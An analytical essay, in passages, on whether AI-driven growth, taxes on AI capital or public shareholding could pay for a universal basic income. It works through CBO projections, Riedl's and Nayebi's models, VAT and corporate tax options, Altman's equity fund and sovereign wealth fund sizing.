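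Inequality among workers can instead raise revenue, as Iselin and Nunn also point out, because the income tax takes a larger fraction of high salaries. In their scenario where all the additional income goes to the top fifth, Dynan and colleagues leave the split between labor and capital unchanged and apply that group's average federal tax rate of 25.9%, instead of the 20.6% average for everyone. The government loses some payroll tax, because Social Security tax stops above a certain salary, but it still collects more overall. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP, compared with 39% when everyone's income rises in proportion. Growth that raises top salaries would therefore help the budget more than growth that raises income from capital such as chips and software.

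The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts that AI will erode the tax base at all. ITIF (2026) calculates that the labor share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall, and that growth would make up the loss by the second year. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined by an average of just 0.1% a year. This is a good argument against fears of a revenue collapse, but revenue can keep rising and still fall far short of funding a basic income, which would need new money equal to more than half of what the government now collects.

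Congress can also change existing law, and lately it has cut taxes. The 2025 tax law reduced projected revenue by $4.9 trillion over about a decade, including $352 billion of corporate tax, according to the American Action Forum. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, while total receipts rose (The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026)). The immediate deduction for equipment probably explains part of the drop. If so, the data center boom is reducing tax revenue for now, although smaller deductions in later years should recover some of it.

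### Claims on the money before any new payment

The government already spends far more than it collects. CBO projects the deficit to grow from 5.8% of GDP in 2026 to 6.7% in 2036, even though revenue rises slightly. Interest grows from 3.3% to 4.6% of GDP, Social Security from 5.2% to 5.9%, and the major health programs from 6.0% to 6.7%. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as defense and education, falls from 5.9% to 4.8%, a decline that may be optimistic.

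Closing a deficit of 6.7% of GDP would use up all of the extra revenue from a decade of 5% growth. At 10% growth with the labor share at 22.9%, the extra revenue left after closing the deficit would be enough to pay every adult about $420 a month.

Spending on some of these programs also rises when the economy grows. New retirees' Social Security benefits rise with wages, and CBO assumes that in the long run Medicare spending per person grows slightly faster than GDP per person. Faster growth saves money on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, because fewer people qualify. On balance, noninterest spending grows more slowly than GDP, so some of the extra revenue is left over.

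A government doesn't have to balance its budget, though. It can keep borrowing as long as its debt doesn't grow faster than the economy. A supporter of basic income could therefore argue that Congress should leave the deficit as it is and spend the new revenue on the payment. Whether this would work depends largely on interest rates.

### Growing out of the debt

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting in 2026 that growth is the only way out of the world's debts. Musk has said much the same about AI and robotics, and Amodei has suggested that "the budget may balance without us doing anything" because growth will be so fast.

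The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a podcast from September 2026, works out how much growth it would take just to stop debt from rising relative to GDP. The rule behind the calculation is roughly:

> real growth needed = real interest rate + (primary deficit ÷ debt)

The primary deficit, which excludes interest, is about 2.6% of GDP, the debt is about 100% of GDP, and the real interest rate is about 1.4%. To keep the debt from rising as a share of GDP, growth would therefore have to be 4.0% a year for a decade, twice the current rate. Natasha Sarin, the president of the Budget Lab, agrees that growth would have to be "in the fours", but she considers this projection very optimistic and would not plan on it.

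The weak point is the interest rate, which CBO expects to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If growth rose from 2% to 4% and the real interest rate also rose by two points, the growth needed would rise to 6%. The government's interest costs would increase only gradually, because higher rates apply to old debt only as it comes due. But Brookings notes that even without an AI boom, CBO projects that the average interest rate on federal debt will exceed the economy's growth rate by 2031.

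Dynan and colleagues' estimate of a 39-point fall in debt, from 175% of GDP to about 136%, already allows for higher interest rates. Only 2 of those points come from revenue rising as a share of GDP, and 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The rest come from noninterest spending growing more slowly than GDP, and a basic income that grew with GDP would have the opposite effect. If interest rates didn't rise, debt would be another 12% of GDP lower. Foreign investors might hold rates down by bringing in capital, while heavy spending on computing and power could push them up further.

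Even the extra half point of productivity growth behind this estimate would be hard to achieve. It means total factor productivity growth of about 1.5% a year, and the United States has fallen short of that pace for most of the past half century, according to a column in The Spokesman-Review.

CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* considers four unfavorable scenarios, each of which would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over the ten years to 2036. One of the four scenarios in the 2024 edition was slower productivity growth. These changes are small next to the $24.4 trillion of deficits that CBO already projects for the decade, and the scenarios are far too mild to be much help in estimating the effects of an AI boom.

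The White House (2026) expects $9.8 trillion of revenue in 2036, or 18.7% of GDP, while CBO expects $8.3 trillion. Some of the $1.5 trillion difference comes from tariffs and tax reforms. Even the full difference is less than half of the $3.2 trillion that a basic income of $1,000 a month would have cost in 2024.

### Riedl's case against waiting for AI

In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (2026), Jessica Riedl, a budget expert at the Brookings Institution, makes the most detailed argument against relying on growth. Riedl starts from the technology boom of the late 1990s, which raised productivity growth by about one percentage point for a decade. If AI did the same, revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036. The 2036 figure is 1.8% of GDP, close to the 1.7% in the 3% row of the first growth table.

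Riedl then adds some savings on federal staff and fraud, and subtracts what an AI boom would cost the government.

| Item | Effect on the budget in 2036 |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue and administrative savings | about +$1 trillion |
| Support for displaced workers and their lost taxes | −$250 billion |
| Interest rates 0.4 points higher | −$240 billion |
| Net saving, including interest on debt avoided | about $600 billion |

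The figure in the last line is a little over an eighth of the $4.4 trillion deficit that Riedl expects in 2036. Riedl expects no large savings from Medicare, because AI could reduce paperwork but also lengthen lives and create expensive new treatments. Longer lives would also mean more years of Social Security payments.

Two assumptions make the result look worse than it might be. Riedl's $4.4 trillion deficit, about 9% of GDP, assumes that current policies continue, while CBO projects $3.1 trillion under current law. The calculation also assumes only one extra point of growth, which is modest by the standards of Musk or Amodei. Riedl argues that even two or three extra points would not come close to balancing the budget. By the simple method, three extra points would bring in about 6% of GDP after ten years. Before any of the offsets, that would nearly close CBO's deficit but cover only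 two thirds of Riedl's.

Riedl estimates that annual productivity growth would have to jump from 1.5% to about 5.5% and stay there to balance the budget. The simple method gives roughly the same result, since ten years of such growth would bring in an extra 8.0% of GDP. Riedl adds that the boom most likely to balance the budget would also be the most likely to create demand for a basic income.

Other economists get a larger gain from growth but find similar offsets. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, simulate a "once-in-a-generation" productivity boom that reduces the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, displaced workers, lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI could together cancel more than half of that improvement. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already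 half fake, economists say*, puts the full gain at $2.2 trillion in 2036. If half of it disappeared, the remaining $1.1 trillion would pay each of today's adults about $340 a month, but spending it this way would leave the deficit as large as it would have been without the boom.

Riedl estimates that a universal benefit of $3,000 a year ($250 a month) would be enough to push the costs of displacement above the new tax revenue. Paying it to every adult would cost about $800 billion a year, nearly all of the $834 billion in new revenue.

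## Taxing or owning AI capital to pay for a basic income

If existing taxes do not raise enough money, a government could try to take a larger share of AI capital income, which goes to the owners of AI systems and of the machines and software they run on. The share the government receives through taxes, fees or public ownership is called public capture. The share needed to pay for a basic income depends on how large AI capital income becomes.

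### Nayebi's model

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculates how productive AI would have to be for its owners' income to fund a large transfer. In the model, machines do a fixed 42% of all tasks and people do the rest. AI makes machines more productive at the tasks they already do by a factor of γ, which equals 1 for automation before AI. It doesn't take over any of people's tasks or create new ones.

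As γ rises, more of the country's income goes to the owners of machines. Some of it covers the cost of running AI, and the government takes its share of the rest:

> money for the transfer = public capture × (1 − operating costs) × capital income

Setting this equal to the cost of the transfer and solving for γ gives the threshold:

> γ = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ)]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
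|---|---|---|
| b | Transfer as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture, from the effective rate of federal corporate tax | 0.145 |
| c | Operating and compliance costs, from estimates of OpenAI's margins | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily one task can substitute for another | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1) ÷ σ | −0.515 |
| A | General productivity (2017 = 1) | 1.068 |
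| κ | Capital stock in years of output | 3.28 |

The value of κ follows from a saving rate of 22%, productivity growth of 1.1% a year and depreciation of 5.6%. Because σ is below 1, people's tasks remain essential however good the machines get.

The last three terms in the denominator come to 0.269 × 0.967 × 0.542, or about 0.141, so machine owners receive 14.1% of GDP when γ is 1. The government gets 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8%, of that. Dividing 0.11 by 0.058 × 0.141 gives about 13.5, and 13.5 to the power 0.66 is 5.6. AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation to fund a transfer of 11% of GDP, roughly the cost of $1,000 a month for every adult. This threshold would be 4.8 with operating costs of 50% and 7.6 with operating costs of 75%. If the government captured 33% instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2.

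### Testing the 5.6 figure

If the government gets 5.8% of capital income and needs 11% of GDP, capital income would have to be about 190% of GDP (11 ÷ 5.8), which is impossible because capital income is part of GDP. The next table repeats this calculation for the other rates Nayebi uses, most of them national corporate tax rates.

| Rate used for public capture | Threshold for γ | Capital income needed, as a share of GDP |
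|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 9% | 7.7 | 306% |
| United States, 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Singapore, 17% | 5.0 | 162% |
| Sweden, 20.6% | 4.4 | 133% |
| Norway, 22% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan, 29.7% | 3.5 | 93% |
| One-third benchmark, 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

Only the last two rows are possible. Even with lower operating costs of 50%, the American figure is impossible because it would require capital income of 152% of GDP.

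The technical appendix doesn't solve the problem, because it shows that capital income's share of output rises with γ but never requires that share to stay below 100%. The model's production function does impose that limit, since workers and machine owners divide all the output between them and workers always get some of it. The proof leaves out this limit by holding the capital stock at 3.28 years of output for every value of γ. At that ratio, capital's share reaches 100% when γ is about 3.6, and the equations have no solution for any higher γ.

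With 14.5% capture and 60% costs, no level of AI productivity would fund the transfer. The government could raise at most 5.8% of GDP, or about $530 a month for each adult in 2024, and only if workers earned nothing. A smaller transfer of 5% of GDP could be funded at an AI productivity threshold of 3.3, but capital would have to receive 86% of all income.

The threshold of 3.2 at 33% capture is at least possible. It leaves workers with 17% of GDP, even less than the 22.9% Tabarrok calculates for the techno-optimist's case.

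Another problem is that, in the production function, a higher γ lowers total output from the same workers and machines, because it works as if the machines had more tasks to cover. Under the model's growth condition, each time γ doubles, the country needs 7.7 times as much capital to keep output on its previous path. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how good AI has to get.

### How much capture a basic income needs

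The model's budget equation is still useful because it holds under any theory of how AI affects the economy. The table shows how much public capture would raise 11% of GDP.

| AI capital income as a share of GDP | With 60% costs | With 30% costs | With no deduction for costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | 79% | 55% |
| 40% | 69% | 39% | 28% |
| 60% | 46% | 26% | 18% |
| 100% | 28% | 16% | 11% |

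A 60% deduction is probably too large for the economy as a whole. Much of what OpenAI spends on computing becomes income for cloud companies and chipmakers, which the government can also tax. With no deduction, capturing 14.5% of capital income would raise 11% of GDP once capital income reached 76% of GDP, about the level in the techno-optimist's case.

But taxes on capital already help pay for existing programs. If capital's share rose from 40% to 77% of GDP, 14.5% of the increase would be only about 5% of GDP. To fund the whole payment from the increase, a government would need to capture 30% of it.

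Nayebi concludes that moving from low to moderate capture brings larger gains than going from there to full nationalization. This is true of the threshold for γ, which falls by 2.3 between 14.5% and 33% capture and by another 1.7 between 33% and 100%. But for a given amount of AI income, doubling capture from 33% to 66% doubles revenue, unless the higher rate discourages investment or drives companies abroad.

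### Choosing a tax

The next table shows what different sources would have to provide to pay every adult $1,000 a month, a gross cost of $3.2 trillion a year.

| Source | Size of the base | What the payment would take |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | Domestic profits of 11.1% of GDP | A 98% rate |
| Capital gains tax on AI companies | $14 trillion, once | All of the tax, for about one year |
| Consumption tax | $17.6 trillion a year | An 18% rate |
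| Tax on land and other natural resources | Under 5% of national income | More than the whole base |
| Public shareholding | Dividends and share sales | A fund of $64 trillion, paying out 5% a year |

Corporate tax is the most direct way to reach the profits of AI companies, but even at a rate of 98%, today's profits would barely cover a basic income. Profits would have to grow much faster than the payment. The tax can also discourage investment. For example, if investors want at least $80 a year after tax from a $1,000 data center, a 50% tax won't stop them from building one that earns $200, because they keep $100, but it will stop them from building one that earns $100, because they would keep only $50.

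Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore distinguish the normal return, here $80, from economic rent, which is any return above that. A 50% tax on rent alone would take $60 from the first data center and $10 from the second, so investors would still build both. A government can approximate such a tax by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on their loans. The United States already allows the immediate deduction for equipment, but it also lets firms deduct much of their interest, so it can subsidize data centers built with borrowed money.

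Rent is hard to identify when investments are risky. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten AI companies, nine fail, and the tenth returns $1,100. The investors have gained only 10% overall, even though the winner's profit looks enormous on its own. If the government takes half of the winner's $1,000 gain and gives nothing back for the failures, the investors lose $400 overall. Korinek and Lockwood note that a proper tax on rent would treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult in practice.

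A capital gains tax reaches the owners of AI shares, including founders whose companies pay no dividends. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values half of the large AI companies at $7 trillion, so the whole would be worth about $14 trillion. If all of that were taxable gain and the owners sold everything at once, the top federal rate of 23.8% would raise $3.3 trillion, enough for one year of payments. Actual revenue would be far lower, because many shareholders don't owe the tax and rich ones can borrow against their shares instead of selling.

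Korinek and Lockwood favor a consumption tax while AI is replacing labor but people still buy most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax at a constant rate works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already have. It doesn't penalize saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

The United States has no national value-added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that most countries use. In *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, Santens calculates that a 10% VAT would raise $1.76 trillion a year by taxing about 80% of the $22 trillion that Americans spend. That is $458 a month for each of 320 million citizens and permanent residents. He also cites a Yale Budget Lab estimate of about $1 trillion, which assumes more exemptions. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would require a VAT of about 18% on Santens's tax base, or 32%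 on the Budget Lab's.

People who live on the payment would pay the tax too. At 18%, someone who spends all $12,000 on taxed goods pays about $1,800 in VAT and gets goods worth about $10,200 before tax. But a person would have to spend about $67,000 a year, before tax, to pay as much in VAT as they receive in basic income.

A consumption tax collects little from owners who spend little of their income. Suppose an owner of AI shares earns $100 million a year and spends $10 million. A 20% tax on capital income collects $20 million, while a 20% consumption tax collects $2 million. If the owner later spends the savings and the returns on them, the government collects tax on that spending. If the owner never spends them, the wealth and the power that comes with it keep growing. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a capital tax reduces inequality more than a consumption tax does, because it falls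 on the most unequally distributed income.

Korinek and Lockwood agree that a consumption tax would fail if AI systems began to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4%. If that capital were worth three years of GDP, the tax would raise 12% of GDP, slightly more than the basic income would cost today.

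Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and nobody can move it abroad. But natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite, so taxing away all of that income would pay each adult less than $460 a month. The share could rise if AI makes most other things abundant, but that might take a long time. Assessors would also have to separate the value of land from the value of the buildings on it.

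Other proposals would tax AI itself, for example with a "token tax" on the text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to services that consumers buy, because taxing the AI that businesses use would make production more expensive. Growiec and colleagues expect the token tax to lose its base over time, because in their model nearly all income eventually goes to computers and robots. They find a tax on this hardware more promising. Under a related proposal, the government would auction a limited number of permits to build computers and robots and pay out the proceeds as a dividend.

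### The Stanford simulation

If one country taxes AI companies much more than others do, the companies may move. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) studies this with a model, built at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that divides the world into 17 regions. People in the model work, save, have children and retire, and firms choose between older technology and new technology that uses more capital and less labor.

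In the main scenario, faster automation makes the US labor share fall ten times as fast over thirty years as it otherwise would. Capital receives 60% of GDP by 2060, compared with about 34% today, and US GDP is more than 70% higher by 2050 than it would be without the faster automation.

Benzell and Ye then model a permanent payment to every American of $5,000 a year in 2022 dollars, on top of existing benefits. For 340 million people, that would cost $1.7 trillion a year, or 5.8% of 2024 GDP, before adjusting the payment for inflation.

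| How the government pays for it | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Higher personal taxes across the board | The bottom 76% of earners gain |
| Higher income tax on top earners | The bottom 76% gain the most |
| Value-added tax | The bottom 76% gain |
| Corporate tax in the United States alone | Businesses leave, and every group loses |

The first three options reduce GDP by about 2% to 3% by 2050 and leave the top 24% of earners worse off. The loss of output is much smaller than the 19.9% that Daruich and Fernández found, partly because the payment per resident is only about half as large.

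The corporate tax fails in the model because raising the money from a fairly small base requires a very high rate, and the businesses that use the most AI can easily move. Benzell and Ye describe this result but don't plot it or say how many businesses leave. The assumption of easy movement may be too strong for the United States, because a company can move its patents and headquarters more easily than its data centers, power supply and American customers. A tax based on where customers are would also be harder to escape than one based on where companies report their profits.

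Benzell and Ye add that a corporate tax would work better if countries raised their rates together. Many governments have already agreed to a minimum corporate tax of 15%. That limits how far countries can undercut one another, but a basic income would need a much higher rate.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed taxing companies and land directly. His premise, as summarized in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, is that advanced AI could push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. Each year, large companies would give an "American Equity Fund" shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay the fund 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and the money to all adults.

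Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double within ten years.

| | Value in 2021 | Value after ten years | Yearly tax at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Total | $80 trillion | $160 trillion | $4.0 trillion |

Dividing $4 trillion among 250 million adults gives each $16,000 a year. Altman's figure was $13,500, or $1,125 a month, because he expected the tax to reduce company and land values somewhat. At 2021 values, without that reduction, the same tax would have paid $8,000, so half of the $16,000 depends on growth after 2021.

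The tax might reduce asset values by more than Altman allowed for. Land that earns $5 a year sells for $100 if buyers want a 5% return. With a yearly tax of 2.5% of its price, it would sell for about $67, because the owner would pay $1.67 in tax and keep $3.33, a 5% return on $67. If company and land values both fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700 a year, or $890 a month.

A company that pays in shares doesn't need cash, which helps young firms that make losses. But if a company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, giving up 2.5% of its value costs shareholders the equivalent of 62.5% of that profit. People also have to sell their shares before they can spend the money, so investors would have to buy a large part of the $2.5 trillion of new shares every year.

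Even so, the plan had a tax rate, a base and a payment. OpenAI's recent proposals are vaguer. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* points out that the document doesn't specify where the fund's initial money would come from. The Decoder reports that it also recommends higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

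By June, the discussion had turned to voluntary gifts of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that Altman had been privately suggesting government ownership to officials since early 2025, and that President Trump had now raised the idea publicly. Industry sources expected companies to donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken 5% in its first two years and continued after that.

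### How large a public fund would have to be

Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, so a donation of 5% of the company would be worth about $43 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. If every large AI company gave 5%, the payment would be about $100.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would instead force the companies to hand over half their shares, along with voting rights and board seats. Columbia Gorge News calculates that a 5% payout from the resulting $7 trillion fund would give each person $1,045 a year, or about $87 a month. That is less than a tenth of a $1,000 monthly payment.

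The fund that a basic income requires is:

> fund needed = yearly cost ÷ payout rate

| Yearly payout | Fund needed for $1,000 a month per adult | Multiple of 2024 GDP | Fund per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $107 trillion | 3.6 | $400,000 |
| 4% | $80 trillion | 2.7 | $300,000 |
| 5% | $64 trillion | 2.2 | $240,000 |

Sanders's fund would have to grow ninefold to pay $1,000 a month even at a 5% payout. If its value rose by 10% a year after payouts, this would take 23 years.

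Norway has a fund about large enough to pay its population a basic income. Its government invests its oil revenue abroad and had built up around $2 trillion by 2025, or about $360,000 for each of 5.6 million residents. Under its guideline of spending about 3% of the fund a year, Norway could pay every resident roughly $890 a month, or every adult more than $1,000. It spends the money on public services instead. An American fund with as much money per person would hold about $120 trillion, four times the country's GDP.

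Alaska's Permanent Fund, which also began with oil money, does pay residents a yearly dividend. It held roughly $80 billion in 2025, or about $108,000 for each of 740,000 residents. The state can withdraw about 5% a year, which would allow payments of $450 a month per resident, but most of that money now goes to the state government. The dividend for all of 2025 was $1,000.

Without an oil field, a country has to fill its fund another way. If the United States set aside 2% of GDP a year, earned 5% a year on the fund after inflation, and its economy grew by 2% a year, it would need about 56 years to build a fund worth 2.7 years of GDP. Borrowing to buy shares would be faster, but the government would keep only what the shares earned above the interest on its debt. If shares returned 7% and the debt cost 5%, paying out $3.2 trillion a year would require $160 trillion of shares.

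Buying early could still be sensible insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest. If AI takes over most work and its owners become very rich, the fund's shares will be worth a lot just when people need the payment. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly, but most people will still have their jobs. The insurance works best if the fund holds shares in many kinds of companies, since competition could keep AI developers' profits low while chipmakers, or firms that merely use AI, do well.

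Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. Norway's oil fields couldn't leave the country, while an AI company can lose its lead to a competitor within months. Many AI companies also make losses and pay no dividends. A fund that held only their shares would have to sell 5% of them every year to pay out 5% of its value, and it would shrink unless share prices rose by more than that.

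Public shareholdings add to what the government collects in tax. If tax takes 14.5% of profits and the public owns 5% of the shares, the public receives about 19% of profits in total. A stake of about 22% would raise that to the 33% in Nayebi's benchmark, and Sanders's 50% stake would raise it to 57%. The 50% transfer would be a one-off tax on existing shareholders, so it wouldn't directly reduce the reward for future investment. Investors might still demand higher returns, or invest elsewhere, if they feared that Congress would repeat it.

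A government can also help people buy capital themselves. Benzell and Ye simulate a program that subsidizes saving by low- and middle-earning Americans under 35 and penalizes early withdrawals. It helps low earners born between 1980 and 2009, but reduces GDP by 0.5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, mainly because of the taxes that fund it and because people with more savings work less. The simulation is weak evidence about the effects of giving citizens existing shares, because that doesn't require anyone to save more.

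### Control as well as cash

Growiec and colleagues consider an economy in which capital earns all income. There, a 100% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, gives people the same incomes as equal ownership of all capital. They expect the tax to work less well in practice, because private owners would still control the capital and have every reason to hide income or move it abroad.

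Trammell and Ho order the schemes by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies within their borders. A state fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever the company moves. If citizens own the shares themselves, they keep their dividends and votes even if the government turns against them.

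The case for this control starts from history. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories and cities made workers valuable and easier to organize. Workers could enforce their demands by going on strike and stopping production. If robots did all the work, a strike by people would have no effect. Trammell and Ho illustrate the point with an extreme scheme in which each citizen owns some machinery and can switch it off. They recognize that this could be very dangerous, and they think the worry behind it may be overdone.

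People could also use their basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide capital anyway:

- People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly.
- Widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person's shares also benefit their neighbors.
- A large fund can invest more cheaply and make better use of its votes than millions of small shareholders can.

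Someone who sells their shares to pay off a debt loses both the income and the control, so Growiec and colleagues would forbid people to sell or accumulate the shares they receive. But a ban on selling takes away much of the control that ownership is supposed to give. A state fund avoids the problem of individual sales, though its shareholder votes could give whoever runs the government great power over the AI industry. Nolan reports that neither Trump's plan nor Sanders's had settled who would run the fund.

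### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have few AI companies to tax or take shares in. When their firms replace local workers with AI from abroad, part of the money once paid in wages goes to American or Chinese companies. Growiec and colleagues note that this can reduce measured inequality at home, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but it also leaves less income to share.

Suppose firms in such a country pay $10 billion a year to a foreign AI company, which makes $4 billion of profit on the sales and reports it in its own country. The first country's corporate tax would collect nothing. A 10% withholding tax, which the buyers deduct from their payments, would raise $1 billion, a quarter of the profit. But tax treaties often limit these taxes, and the AI company could raise its prices to pass the tax on to its customers.

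A VAT is easier to collect, since it applies to what people buy wherever the seller is based. It would also capture some of the gains when local companies use AI to sell more. But it mostly taxes the country's own consumers, so it can spread the income that stays in the country more evenly but can't bring back much of the income that has left.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. A company with a tenth of its sales in Brazil would contribute to a Brazilian fund based on that tenth, even if it had no office there. Brazil could enforce this by denying companies that refused access to its market, but a small country that did the same might lose the service. Any country that can afford to save can also buy AI shares on the stock market, as Norway does.

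Faster automation could also hurt these countries by raising interest rates. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, high returns in the United States attract investment from the rest of the world, which makes borrowing more expensive everywhere. Countries with cheap labor delay adopting the new technology (China waits until 2046) and grow more slowly than they would have without it. World GDP in 2050 is almost unchanged, despite the boom in the United States. In more extreme scenarios, so much capital leaves Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa that their governments can't afford the welfare payments they had planned.

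A basic income funded by one country's AI companies would therefore not reach many of the people whom AI makes poorer. Nayebi mentions internationally governed funds as one possible response, and argues that a company's home country doesn't have the only legitimate claim to its profits, since workers, users and data from many countries contribute to them. But if the yearly payout from Sanders's $7 trillion fund were shared among 8 billion people, each would get about $44, or 12 cents a day.
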